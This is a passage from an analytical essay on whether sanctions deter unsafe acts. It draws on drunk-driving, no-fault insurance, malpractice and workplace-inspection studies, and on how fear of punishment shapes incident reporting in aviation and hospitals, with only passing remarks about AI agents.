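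They also describe two alternatives to incentives that a safety engineer would recognize. One is to restrict what the agent can do. At Bhopal, for instance, the company could have required consent from someone with no budget to meet before anyone switched off the refrigeration. The other is to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one person under strong incentives and the rest to someone on a fixed wage. For example, a worker paid by the piece has reason to neglect the machine, so someone else should maintain it.

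A sanction for the harm itself avoids part of the problem, because it covers every kind of care, including kinds nobody can see. But accidents are rare. A plant that skips the 4,000 precaution will have no accident in 99 years out of 100, so the absence of an accident is very weak evidence of how careful its managers were.

### Having to explain a decision

A penalty gives people a reason to avoid a loss, and having to explain themselves might also change how well they think. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of psychological research and found that, depending on the circumstances, accountability can weaken people's biases, leave them unchanged or make them worse.

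Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. For accountability to help, people must know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision. They must respect the audience but not know its views, and they must be under no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Tetlock calls this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience".

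The conditions make sense if the benefit comes from self-criticism. Someone who knows what the boss wants to hear can just say it, and someone with a past decision to defend will look for reasons why it was right. A manager who switched off a safety system last year and must now justify keeping it off will find it hard to reconsider. Most inquiries after accidents do not meet the last condition, because they ask people to account for something they have already done.

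*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) contrasts answering for how one reached a decision with answering for how it turned out. Where accidents are rare, a reviewer who looks only at results will, in almost any year, find nothing wrong at the plant without the precaution. A reviewer who asks how the managers decided can discover that they never considered the precaution, and managers who expect the question have a reason to consider it. But the argument about measurement applies to reviews of process too, since people may put their effort into making a decision look well documented.

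A penalty acts mainly on a controller's goal, while a duty to explain can improve the controller's model of the process by making someone check it. Tetlock's conditions do not include punishment. The audience may be able to punish, but the decision-makers mainly need to take its opinion seriously.

### Which unsafe acts a threat can reach

A threat can make a controller more careful only if the controller foresees that an act may bring the sanction and is able to act differently. The sanction also has to add to what the controller already stands to lose, because someone who is afraid enough of the accident itself will take the precaution anyway.

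To add this last condition to the model, suppose the actor personally loses an amount k in an accident, apart from any sanction. The actor then minimizes x + p(x)·(k + q·s). In the example, an owner who would personally lose 800,000 or more buys the precaution without any sanction. A pilot is aboard the aircraft, so k is the pilot's life, and for most precautions a fine can add almost nothing. Shavell suspects that something similar is true of drivers, who drive safely mainly because they fear injury and criminal charges. He concludes that the huge number of lawsuits over car accidents may be largely a waste. A nurse does not receive the drug she administers, and an executive may work a thousand miles from the plant, so for them k is small and a sanction can add more. An AI agent would seem to have no k, and whether a sanction could matter to it is an open question.

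Whether an unsafe act involves foresight and a choice depends on the kind of act. Safety researchers commonly use a classification devised by the psychologist James Reason. *Understanding models of error and how they apply in clinical practice*, an article for pharmacists, gives its four categories as slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. The main division among the errors is between failures to carry out a plan and failures in the plan itself. According to Reason's *Understanding adverse events* (1995), these have different mechanisms and need different remedies.

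In a slip, a person means to do the right thing but does something else, like a nurse who reaches for one vial and picks up the one next to it. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. Neither involves a choice at the time, so the threat of a sanction can't deter the error at that moment, but it could influence earlier choices. Shavell distinguishes a driver's care at a given instant, which a sneeze or a moment's inattention can disrupt, from the driver's general habit of attention, which the driver can control. Similarly, a pilot can decide to sleep before a flight, and a nurse can decide to read every label aloud. A sanction might therefore reduce the number of slips, even though it can't prevent any particular one. The effect is likely to be small where the cause is a confusing label or a double shift that the nurse did not choose.

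A mistake is a plan that goes wrong even though the person carries it out as intended. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* thought the doors were shut, so he had no reason to expect that leaving the mooring would lead to a disaster or a penalty. A threat can prevent such mistakes only if it makes people check beliefs they have no particular reason to doubt. It might do so when a check is quick and people know that such beliefs are often wrong. For the ferry, a better remedy is an indicator light on the bridge, which can alert a captain even if he isn't worried about the doors.

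A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, and the theory fits violations best. The managers at Bhopal knew what the manual required, could have complied, and had a financial reason not to. But people who commit violations do not always foresee the danger. The operators at Chernobyl broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another before the reactor exploded. They were in the plant themselves and would hardly have continued if they had expected an explosion, so the threat of a sanction for causing one would not have stopped them. A sanction for switching off a safety system could have worked even on people who were sure that nothing would happen, because they needed only to know the rule and expect someone to enforce it.

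However, the rule being enforced has to be a good one. Since most departures from procedure do no harm, penalizing every violation would suppress the sensible ones along with the reckless ones. Reason (2000) argues that organizations should agree on a line between blameless and blameworthy acts, and where they draw it affects both what people report and how they behave.

People also commit some violations almost without deciding to. Becker notes that people who act on impulse are supposed to respond little to the size of a punishment, and that the young probably respond less than others to consequences far in the future. But he cites some of his earlier work, which suggests that impulsive people may cut back as much as anyone else when a price goes up. Finding out how far either claim holds at work would require measurements on real drivers and doctors.

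### Deterring a controller or removing one

Removing a dangerous controller from the role requires none of these conditions. A surgeon with failing eyesight may care deeply about the patients but be unaware of the problem and unable to correct it. A threat cannot help in that case, but the hospital can stop the surgeon from operating.

Removing controllers makes a system safer only if some controllers are more dangerous than others and somebody can tell which. Suppose a company employs 100 operators. Ninety-five of them each have a 1 percent chance of causing an accident in a given year, and the other five each have a 10 percent chance. The company should expect 1.45 accidents a year, of which the five cause 0.5. Replacing those five with ordinary operators would cut the expected number by almost a third, to 1.0, without anybody behaving differently. If all 100 operators were equally risky,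 replacing any of them with a similar operator would not reduce the expected number of accidents.

Identifying the five is the difficult part. If the company dismisses everyone who causes an accident, about two-thirds of them will be ordinary operators who had bad luck. A company that dismisses people freely may also often replace experienced operators with inexperienced ones.

Removal can also happen before any accident. Shavell discusses rules that keep people with too few assets out of a risky activity, and gatekeepers such as lenders, who can stop a project by refusing to finance it. These measures prevent accidents, but they are not sanctions, because nobody has done anything wrong yet.

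After a wave of licence suspensions, deterrence should make people who were not suspended more careful, because they want to keep their licences. Removal changes only who is at work, not how the remaining people behave. A fine leaves the person in the role, so if accidents fall after a regulator raises fines, removal is unlikely to be the reason unless the fines drive people out of the business.

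## What studies of drivers, doctors and workplaces find

Courts usually punish dangerous people more heavily than safe ones, which makes deterrence hard to measure. If heavily punished drivers later crash more often than lightly punished ones, the penalties may have had no effect, or judges may have recognized the worst drivers and punished them more. Researchers therefore look for cases where something unrelated to dangerousness decided how much punishment people faced.

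### Drunk drivers just above and below the limit

Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, used Washington State's two blood alcohol thresholds to estimate how harsher punishment affects later drunk driving. A driver of legal drinking age commits an offence at 0.08 or more and an aggravated offence above 0.15. For a first offence, a level above 0.15 raises the minimum financial penalty from $865.50 to $1,120.50, the minimum jail time from 24 to 48 hours, and the loss of the licence from 90 days to a year.

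A driver who tests at 0.079 is about as drunk as one who tests at 0.081. Which side of the line a driver lands on depends on factors such as food, metabolism and how fast they drank, which nobody can plan precisely enough to choose a side. So drivers just above and just below the line are alike on average, but the law treats them very differently. Using a regression discontinuity design, Hansen estimated how the chance of reoffending varies with blood alcohol on each side of a line and then measured the jump at the line. This method would fail if drivers or police could push results to one side, but Hansen found no build-up of tests just below either line. Drivers on the two sides were also similar in age, sex, race, previous tests and whether they had just had an accident.

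The full records contain 512,964 breath tests, and the main estimates use those from 1999 to 2007. Hansen counted a driver as reoffending if, within four years, police stopped them again on suspicion of drunk driving and the driver took or refused a test.

| | At the 0.08 line | At the 0.15 line |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the estimate | 95,111 | 146,626 |
| Reoffended, just below the line | 10.3 percent | 12.5 percent |
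| Change just above the line | down 2.1 points | down 1.0 point |
| Change in the average fine | up 32 percent | up 9 percent |
| Change in average jail time | up 44 percent | up 8 percent |

Hansen reports relative falls in reoffending of 17 percent and 9 percent, although the first is nearer 20 percent when calculated from the figures in the table. Drivers below the lower threshold could still face a lesser charge such as negligent driving, and their average fine was more than $500. The study therefore compares heavier punishment with lighter punishment rather than with none.

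Drivers police had tested before responded more strongly. At the lower line, their reoffending rate fell by 5.3 percentage points from 17.2 percent, or by 3.8 points when Hansen used only drivers closer to the line. They may have responded more because a further conviction would bring a much harsher penalty. A second offence carries at least 30 days in jail, and a third at least 90.

Repeat tests are an imperfect measure of drunk driving, because some punished drivers may have kept drinking and driving but taken more care not to attract attention. The study's most direct evidence about harm comes from accidents. At the lower line, the share of drivers who later had an accident that led to an alcohol test also fell, by 0.3 percentage points from 0.8 percent, though Hansen found no clear change at the upper line.

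The drivers just below the line have also learned that they can be stopped while drunk and get off fairly lightly. Part of the gap between the two groups could come from these drivers becoming bolder, and the study's design cannot separate this from greater caution among drivers above the line. It also cannot count people who have never driven drunk because they fear the penalty. Hansen cites earlier studies of that wider effect, which found that traffic deaths fell by up to 7.2 percent in American states that lowered the limit from 0.10 to 0.08.

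### Losing the licence or learning a lesson

Washington's Department of Licensing suspends or revokes the licence of a driver who fails the test, even if a court later dismisses the charges. Punished drivers might therefore reoffend less simply because they are off the road. If so, the fall should be concentrated in the period when they have no licence. Hansen split the four years into shorter windows to check:

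| Days after the first test | Reoffended, just below 0.08 | Change above 0.08 | Reoffended, just below 0.15 | Change above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 | 1.4 percent | −0.3 points | 1.4 percent | −0.02 points |
| 91 to 365 | 2.5 percent | −0.7 points | 2.3 percent | −0.1 points |
| 366 to 730 | 3.1 percent | −0.4 points | 2.6 percent | −0.07 points |
| 731 to 1,460 | 4.1 percent | −0.4 points | 5.4 percent | −0.5 points |

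At the lower threshold, a first offender loses their licence for 90 days. Only about a sixth of the total fall occurred during those 90 days, and the largest part came in the next nine months.

The upper line is a sharper test because a first offender just below it gets the licence back after 90 days, while one just above it has to wait a year. If removal explained the result, the difference should appear between day 91 and day 365. The estimate for that period is a tenth of a point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The only clear fall came in the third and fourth years, when most drivers in both groups could legally drive again. The timing is weaker evidence about repeat offenders, who lose their licences for two years or more, but almost nine in ten of the drivers near the lower line had no previous test.

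Removal probably contributed so little because a suspension does not physically stop anybody from driving. Hansen reports that reoffending during a suspension is quite common, and that drunk drivers who reoffend most often do so within 60 days. Some drivers also keep a restricted licence by paying for an ignition interlock, which tests the driver's breath before the car will start. The result therefore shows only that a weak form of removal did little. A hospital can keep a surgeon from operating far more easily than a state can keep a driver out of a car.

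Treatment may also explain the fall in reoffending, since courts can send drunk drivers to alcohol assessments, treatment or meetings with victims. These orders became much more common at the lower line but hardly changed overall at the upper one, where reoffending also fell. Hansen also checked whether other crimes for which police test suspects for alcohol, such as assault, became less frequent. They did not, but only about two drivers in a thousand had such a test, so even a fairly large change would have been hard to detect.

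That leaves deterrence, though not quite the kind in Becker's model, where people weigh the penalty for their next offence. Drivers just above 0.15 reoffended 9 percent less than those just below it, even though both groups faced the same statutory penalties for another offence. In Washington, those penalties depend on how many offences a driver already has, not on whether the last one was aggravated. Under Becker's model, the extra fine and longer suspension that drivers above the threshold had already received should not have affected whether they reoffended.

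Criminologists call this specific deterrence, meaning a response to a punishment already received rather than to the threat of another. Hansen suggests that drivers may not have known how unpleasant the penalties were, or that the experience made them more vivid. Drivers above the upper line also had somewhat longer probation, which would make the consequences of another offence worse while it lasted. Hansen thinks the longer probation was a secondary factor, because the largest fall came after probation had ended for most drivers.

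### When victims cannot sue

Most careless driving, unlike drunk driving, is not a crime, and the main legal sanction for it is having to pay damages to the victim. No-fault insurance weakens that sanction because each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, whoever caused the accident, and victims can sue only if their injuries or losses pass some threshold. If the threat of a lawsuit makes people drive carefully, road deaths should rise when a state adopts no-fault. Such a rise could not come from fewer dangerous drivers losing their licences, because no-fault laws do not change who is allowed to drive.

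Sixteen American states adopted no-fault insurance between 1971 and 1976, and researchers have disagreed about the results ever since. Elisabeth Landes reported in 1982 that the laws had increased traffic deaths. Four years later, Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (Loughran, 2001) used data from 1967 to 1989 and found no evidence that no-fault had raised fatal accident rates in the sixteen states. It also found no correlation between no-fault and a state's overall accident rate or its rate of driver negligence. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) covered all the states from 1968 to 1994, accounted for states choosing their own laws, and found more deaths under no-fault.

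Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, argue that earlier studies did not separate the effects of two changes. States that adopted no-fault limits on lawsuits generally made insurance compulsory at the same time, and compulsory insurance may affect driving too. To isolate the limits on lawsuits, Cohen and Dehejia used only states and years with either no-fault or compulsory insurance. They also compared each state with itself over time, which matters because deaths per mile were about an eighth lower in no-fault states than elsewhere, presumably for reasons unrelated to insurance law.

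They estimate that no-fault insurance increased road deaths by about 6 percent. They equate this to between 2,400 and 3,200 lives a year, which seems to apply the 6 percent to the whole country, including the many states that never adopted no-fault. Deaths rose more in states that set a higher threshold for lawsuits, as one would expect if lawsuits were the deterrent.

One reason for caution is that the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant when Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four years around a law's adoption. They attribute this to the loss of data, which is reasonable, but a short window is also the best protection against confusing the laws' effects with those of slow changes that happened at the same time.

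The other reason is that few states can have contributed much to the 6 percent estimate. Kansas, Michigan and Minnesota, for instance, made insurance compulsory in the same year that they adopted no-fault, so they enter the sample with no-fault already in force and have no earlier period for comparison. The estimate must depend largely on states that had only one of the two rules for a time. Massachusetts and New York had compulsory insurance before they adopted no-fault, while Georgia and Nevada later dropped no-fault but kept compulsory insurance. An unrelated change in road deaths in a few of these states could have changed the estimate considerably.

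Cohen and Dehejia also studied what happens when drivers buy liability insurance, which protects them from paying damages themselves. They estimate that deaths rise by 2 percent for every percentage point of motorists who become insured. This is hard to believe, because if those motorists previously caused about 1 percent of deaths, insurance would have to triple the deaths they cause, to about 3 percent. Cohen and Dehejia note that uninsured people may be riskier drivers to begin with, which would make the implied increase less extreme. But two of their three direct estimates of how compulsory insurance affected deaths show no clear change in either direction. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured, and were now breaking the law, took more care.

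*On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, links increases in the minimum insurance that drivers must buy to higher traffic death rates.

These studies make it fairly likely that liability has some effect on how carefully people drive, but they do not establish how large the effect is, and there is still a serious possibility that Loughran's finding of no effect is correct. Shavell suspects that drivers are careful mainly because they fear being hurt, which would explain why the effect is so hard to find. Insurance would also help explain it, because a driver with good cover who injures somebody loses only a no-claims discount. No-fault laws therefore removed a sanction that was already weak for most people.

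### Doctors and damage caps

Patients harmed by negligent treatment can sue for malpractice. Many American states have capped the damages that courts may award, usually those for pain and suffering. A cap reduces the sanction without changing who may practise, so researchers can use these laws to test deterrence, much as they use no-fault laws for drivers.

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies that compared the quality of care where doctors and hospitals faced more or less risk of liability. Most of the studies found no association between liability risk and the outcomes they measured, which included deaths, avoidable hospital stays and injuries at birth.

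By contrast, Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that preventable events such as infections and complications after surgery became more frequent in hospitals after their states adopted caps on damages in the early 2000s. They compared these hospitals with hospitals in other states and found that the increase grew over several years.

The studies may disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Whether a patient dies depends mainly on how ill they are, so death rates could easily fail to reflect a small change in how careful doctors are. A count of events that good care usually prevents is more likely to reflect it. But such counts come from billing records, and hospitals can change how they record complications.

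If the caps had only made doctors less afraid of lawsuits, the increase would probably have been less gradual. A surgeon who was careful only because of lawsuits could relax as soon as the cap took effect. A hospital with less to lose might postpone new equipment, leave a safety post unfilled or let a training programme lapse, and the effects on patients would appear years later. The caps may therefore have worked more through hospitals' decisions than through individual doctors, but hospital-level data can't confirm this.

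### Inspections and what comes with them

Workplace inspectors often visit after an accident or a run of injuries, and injuries would usually fall afterwards even if the inspector did nothing. Suppose a warehouse averages five injuries a year but has nine one year, which prompts an inspection. It will probably have about five again the next year.

In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied employers in hazardous industries that California's workplace safety agency had chosen at random for inspection. They compared these employers with similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. Injuries and the cost of injury claims fell more at the inspected workplaces. They detected no harm to employment or sales.

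Because employers were chosen for inspection at random, this is strong evidence that inspections prevent injuries, but weaker evidence about the effect of sanctions. An inspector can fine an employer, but can also point out a missing machine guard that nobody had noticed and order the employer to fit one. The guard will prevent injuries whether or not the employer fears another fine. In thermostat terms, the fine acts on the employer's goal, while the inspection also supplies feedback and sometimes dictates the control action.

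Tompa and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on the enforcement of workplace safety rules. They found good evidence that injuries fell after inspections with penalties, but not after inspections without them. The penalties may have caused this difference, but it could also arise because inspectors penalize workplaces where they find violations, and these workplaces have more to correct. Correcting the violations could reduce injuries even if the fines had no influence on employers.

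Researchers could separate the effect of fines from the effect of corrections if inspectors ordered the same corrections everywhere but chose at random which employers also paid a fine. A less intrusive method is to study workplaces that no inspector has visited. If injuries fall at an uninspected factory after a nearby one receives a large fine, deterrence is the likely explanation, because no inspector ordered corrections at the uninspected factory.

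The main advantage of studying no-fault insurance and damage caps is that they avoid this problem, since a change in liability law involves no official visit or repair. But states do not adopt these laws at random, so some other difference between them could explain the results. Washington's blood alcohol thresholds are a rare case in which drivers fall on either side almost at random and the timing also shows whether removing drivers from the road was responsible.

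### Choices, errors and who pays

Sanctions appear to influence deliberate choices but do little to prevent errors by skilled people. Punishment reduces drunk driving, which is a violation. Much medical harm comes from slips, lapses and mistakes, and most studies find no link between liability and the quality of care. One would expect this difference because unsafe acts arise in different ways.

But the sanctions in these studies differ as much as the acts do. A convicted drunk driver personally serves the jail sentence and pays the fine. A doctor who loses a malpractice case normally has an insurer to pay the damages, and the premium often depends more on the doctor's specialty than on their record. Doctors might respond strongly to a penalty they had to bear themselves. Comparing drunk drivers with doctors therefore can't show whether the kind of act matters or only the size of the personal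 loss.

Comparing drunk driving with ordinary careless driving is a little better, because the people and the task are similar. Drunk driving, the deliberate offence, again responds more clearly to punishment. But careless drivers are also usually insured, so the comparison can't separate the effect of insurance from the effect of intent. A clean test would apply the same sanction to deliberate violations and to slips by the same group of people, and none of these studies does that.

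Hansen's results are evidence against the common belief that punishment has no effect on people who act on impulse. Drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.15 are very drunk, many probably have a drinking problem, and few can be weighing the consequences carefully when they start the car. Yet those punished more harshly reoffended less. They may well have made the relevant decision earlier in the evening, when they were sober and chose whether to take the car.

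The workplace studies and the gradual increase in hospital harm both suggest that employers respond to sanctions, and employers usually have more to lose than any one employee. These results fit the claim that sanctions work better on employers than on workers. But no study here tests that claim directly by comparing accidents in places where employers face a penalty with accidents in places where workers face the same one.

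### Certainty and severity

Hansen's two lines offer some indirect evidence on whether certainty deters more than severity. Giving equal weight to fines, jail, treatment and licence suspension, he calculates that immediate punishments increased by an average of 71 percent at the lower line and 74 percent at the upper one. By this crude measure, punishment increased about equally at both lines, yet reoffending fell roughly twice as much at the lower one.

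One difference between the thresholds is that punishment became more certain at the lower one. The share of drivers fined rose by about 16 percentage points from 69 percent, and the share jailed rose by about 11 points from 31 percent. At the upper threshold, 0.15, the share fined and the chance of a dismissal or acquittal did not change, and the share jailed rose by only a point. Drivers above 0.15 faced harsher penalties but not more certain ones, and they responded less.

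Crossing the lower line also gives a driver an offence that increases the penalties for the next one, by an average of 97 percent in Hansen's estimate. That threat, rather than the higher chance of punishment, could explain the larger response. The chance of punishment also rose only for drivers whom police had already stopped, whereas "certainty" usually means the chance of being caught in the first place.

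The severity of a penalty has a measurable but modest effect of its own. Hansen calculates that a 10 percent harsher penalty goes with about 2 percent less repeat drunk driving at the lower blood-alcohol threshold and about 1 percent less at the upper one. If the relationship held for larger changes, which is doubtful, doubling a penalty would cut repeat offences by roughly a tenth to a fifth.

Other research that Hansen reviews mostly suggests that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Violent offenders, thieves and speeding drivers all offend less when enforcement increases. Young people respond little to the large jump in penalties when they turn 18, and harsher prison conditions seem to make prisoners more likely to reoffend. But in California, offenders who faced life in prison for a third conviction committed fewer crimes. Because these studies cover different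 crimes and different people, they can't establish how much more certainty matters than severity.

Cohen and Dehejia find that compulsory insurance laws reduced the share of uninsured motorists by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13 percent. Some states also checked a driver's insurance after an accident, which made no clear difference. Others required proof of insurance at vehicle registration, which reduced the share by a further 1.7 points. Most drivers do not expect to have an accident, so they can ignore a check that follows one, but they have to show proof of insurance to register a car.

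The outcome in that case was whether people had insurance, not how safely they drove, and a registration office can refuse to register people as well as deter them with the threat of a penalty. Still, the result fits the point about the Chernobyl operators. People who are sure that nothing will go wrong can ignore a penalty for causing an accident, but they can less easily ignore a penalty for breaking a rule that somebody routinely checks.

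## How fear of punishment affects incident reporting, and the just-culture answer

No inspector can watch every altitude a pilot selects or every dose a nurse draws up. When such an error does no harm, the person who made it is often the only one who knows about it. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) quotes an American official who complained in 1966 that the aviation industry did not make use of near-accidents, even though they left "a live crew and an intact aircraft to tell the story". By 2007, Denmark's aviation authority, where Christensen was a director, had spent five years running a system meant to make people less afraid to report.

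### Why people keep quiet

Shavell's way of reasoning about precautions works for reports too. Suppose a pilot has made an error that could bring a penalty of s. If the pilot reports it, there is a chance r that the penalty follows. If the pilot keeps quiet, there is a chance d that someone finds out and imposes the penalty anyway. Let b stand for whatever the pilot gains from reporting, such as getting a misleading chart corrected. Reporting pays when

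b > (r − d)·s

After a crash, everyone knows that something went wrong, so d is high and silence offers less protection. After a near miss, d may be close to zero, and then even a remote threat of punishment can keep the pilot quiet. If the pilot would lose 10,000 from the penalty and one report in a hundred leads to it, reporting means an average loss of 100, which is a lot when the report mainly helps strangers.

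Near misses also provide most of the information. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by a group from airlines, regulators and unions, repeats an estimate that there may be several hundred unreported incidents for each major fatal accident. Investigating those incidents properly might have revealed the underlying problem in time to prevent the accident. The estimate can only be rough because nobody can count unreported incidents.

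Regulators and employers can encourage reporting by lowering r through immunity and confidentiality, or by raising b through a short form and a visible result. They can also penalize failure to report, but this deters silence only in proportion to d. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, drew a similar list from two successful aviation schemes, and added that the office collecting the reports should have no power to discipline anyone. The two practitioners he relies on, one at NASA and one at British Airways, warn that disciplining a single reporter could stop the flow of useful reports. People respond to what they believe r to be, and one well-known case can change that belief across a whole profession.

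### Denmark and the Netherlands

Until 2001, Danish pilots filed incident reports voluntarily, and the law did not protect them from the press or from prosecution. In 1997 the freedom of information act forced the aviation authority to disclose the reports' contents. Operators complained, the accident investigation board stopped sending the authority supplementary information, and there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. Christensen mentions no increase in penalties, but outsiders could now read the reports, so pilots who filed them had more reason to expect a prosecution or a newspaper story.

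In 2000 the chairman of the Danish controllers' association described the obstacles to reporting on prime-time television. The next year Parliament voted unanimously to change the law, and the new rules took effect that August. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, sets out these rules. The law requires people to report occurrences and forbids the authorities to disclose the reports or prosecute people on the basis of reports they have filed. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, the immunity applies only to reports filed within 72 hours and does not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse.

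| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Flight reports | Voluntary reports only | Up by more than 75 percent |
| Air traffic controllers' reports, all kinds | 15 in a year | 980 in the first year |
| Controllers' reports of aircraft that came too close together | 15 in a year | 40 to 50 in the first year |
| All reports to the authority | Half the 1996 level in 1998 | 3,617 in 2002, and about 3,700 a year up to March 2007 |

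Most of the increase from 15 to 980 reports came from kinds of event that controllers had not reported before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, which are a fairer comparison, roughly tripled. Such events are unlikely to have tripled in a year, so controllers had probably not been reporting most of them.

Denmark made three legal changes at once, and Naviair, which runs the country's air traffic control, also set up an investigation department, let controllers report electronically and briefed them on the law. We therefore can't tell from the figures how much of the rise was due to immunity. The duty to report probably did little by itself to reveal errors that nobody else saw, because a threat to punish silence works only if somebody might discover what was hidden. It may have mattered more when aircraft came too close to each other, since radar records those cases. Denmark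 stopped using reports to punish errors, but it began to punish people for hiding them.

In the Netherlands, reporting fell after a prosecution. On 10 December 1998, a tow truck was pulling a Boeing 747 across a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility. An assistant controller, who had no ground radar screen, passed on her interpretation of some unclear radio messages from the driver. A trainee controller saw the tow at the edge of the runway on his own screen, assumed from this that the crossing was over, and cleared a Delta Air Lines jet for take-off. His coach was busy supervising the rest of the tower. The Delta pilots saw the 747 in front of them and stopped.

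SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022) reports that two years after the incident, a prosecutor charged all three controllers with providing air traffic control in a dangerous manner. In August 2001 a judge acquitted the assistant and sentenced the trainee and the coach to a fine of about $450 or 20 days in jail. In September 2002 a higher court found all three guilty but imposed no sentence. During the proceedings, the number of incident reports from controllers fell by 50 percent. "We are still suffering because of it," the head of the Dutch air traffic service told Moxon, a journalist at *Flight International*.

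A fine of $450, later withdrawn, may have been enough to stop controllers from filing reports because they lose so little by not filing, though it would hardly persuade a plant owner to buy a precaution. The sentence was also a small part of what the three defendants went through, and the appeal court acknowledged that the prosecution had deeply affected their lives. Reporting therefore probably depends less on how severe penalties are than on whether people expect any legal trouble at all.

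Neither the Dutch nor the Danish evidence comes from a controlled experiment. The Dutch figure comes without the underlying counts, and the organizations that repeat it were campaigning to protect controllers from prosecution. Air traffic also fell after the attacks of September 2001, which could account for some of the drop in reports, but traffic fell by much less than half. The Danish evidence is stronger because reports fell when protection weakened and rose when it improved, which is harder to attribute to coincidence.

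Fear also affects what people say after an incident that everyone knows about. In *Just Culture in Switzerland*, Hummel and Baumgartner (2023) describe how a prosecutor used the official safety investigation of a 2011 incident at Zurich airport to charge Fabian Hummel, the controller on duty. The last court acquitted him after more than eight years, and he did not work in the tower again until 2021. The international controllers' federation, IFATCA (2026), now advises controllers to make no written statement without legal advice, and tells its member associations to warn controllers that prosecutors may use what they say to investigators. This advice is sensible for the controller, but Leveson's method depends on finding out what the controller believed at the time, and a statement that a lawyer has checked may leave that out.

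### The American bargain

The United States set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, after an airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no authority over them. NASA's staff remove the names, enter the facts in a database and destroy the original reports. They have sent about 1,700 alerts about hazards such as faulty navigation aids and confusing procedures.

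In return, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives punishment. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it does not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if certain conditions hold. NASA lists them:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the past five years.
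- The pilot sent the report within ten days.

These terms protect the acts that the threat of punishment is least able to prevent. A pilot who deliberately flies below the minimum altitude can still lose the licence, and a pilot who keeps making mistakes soon loses the protection. The waiver may weaken deterrence a little, since a pilot who can count on it has slightly less reason to stay careful, but nobody seems to have measured this. Some developers now try a similar approach with AI models, rewarding them for confessing to misconduct.

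Reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 2,000 a month in the mid-1990s. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) also invites controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers to contribute. The growth suggests that people trust the system, but it can't show how much the waiver matters, because there was no comparable period without the waiver and air traffic also grew.

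### What a count of reports can show

The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose the nurses on one ward make 100 errors a year and report a fifth of them, while those on another make 60 and report half. The first ward will file 20 reports and the second, which is safer, will file 30, so a manager who rewards low report counts will reward the more dangerous ward.

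In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected American hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer drug errors. Across the eight units she studied, however, detected errors were more frequent where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. She concluded that the figures depended on people's willingness to report errors as well as on the errors they made, and that this willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences.

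In the punitive units, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, nurse managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made a mistake said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Units within the same hospital could differ in this way, so how much people report depends partly on their immediate boss, regardless of the law or hospital policy.

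Eight units is a small sample, and the correlation alone could also mean that friendly, well-run units really do make more errors. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), Edmondson told an audience in 2019 that the result made her suspect that better teams are more willing to talk about errors. Further investigation found that the best teams did have a more open climate, which makes her explanation plausible but does not establish how many errors each unit actually made.

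Immunity can also distort which events people report. Leveson cites a NASA study of nine years of helicopter incidents and accidents in the American database, in which violations of federal regulations were by far the largest category. According to the study, pilots may have reported violations to obtain immunity, so the category's size need not match how often pilots break the rules. An analyst who treated the database as a representative sample of what happens in helicopters would conclude that rule-breaking is the main problem.

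Danish figures on runway incursions, meaning aircraft or vehicles on a runway when they should not be there, show how hard it is to interpret a trend in incident reports. The authority noticed the problem in the new reports and ran a campaign in the autumn of 2002. In private aviation, reported incursions rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. The campaign may have first made pilots more willing to report incursions and then made incursions rarer, but the number could also have fallen because pilots lost interest in reporting. The reports did show that most of the problem involved leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, and the authority could act on that without knowing the true rate.

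British Airways' policy was to discipline staff over a reported incident only if no reasonably prudent employee would have taken the same risk. Reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number that the airline classed as high or severe risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Reason takes this as a sign of success, and it is more encouraging than a rise in reports alone, although the airline itself assigned the risk classes. The airline also scanned flight data recorders for events outside safe limits, and kept the crews' names from management. Fear of punishment doesn't affect what the recorders capture, so comparing their data with the pilots' reports would show what share of events pilots report. Making this comparison before and after a prosecution would measure the effect of fear much better than counting reports.

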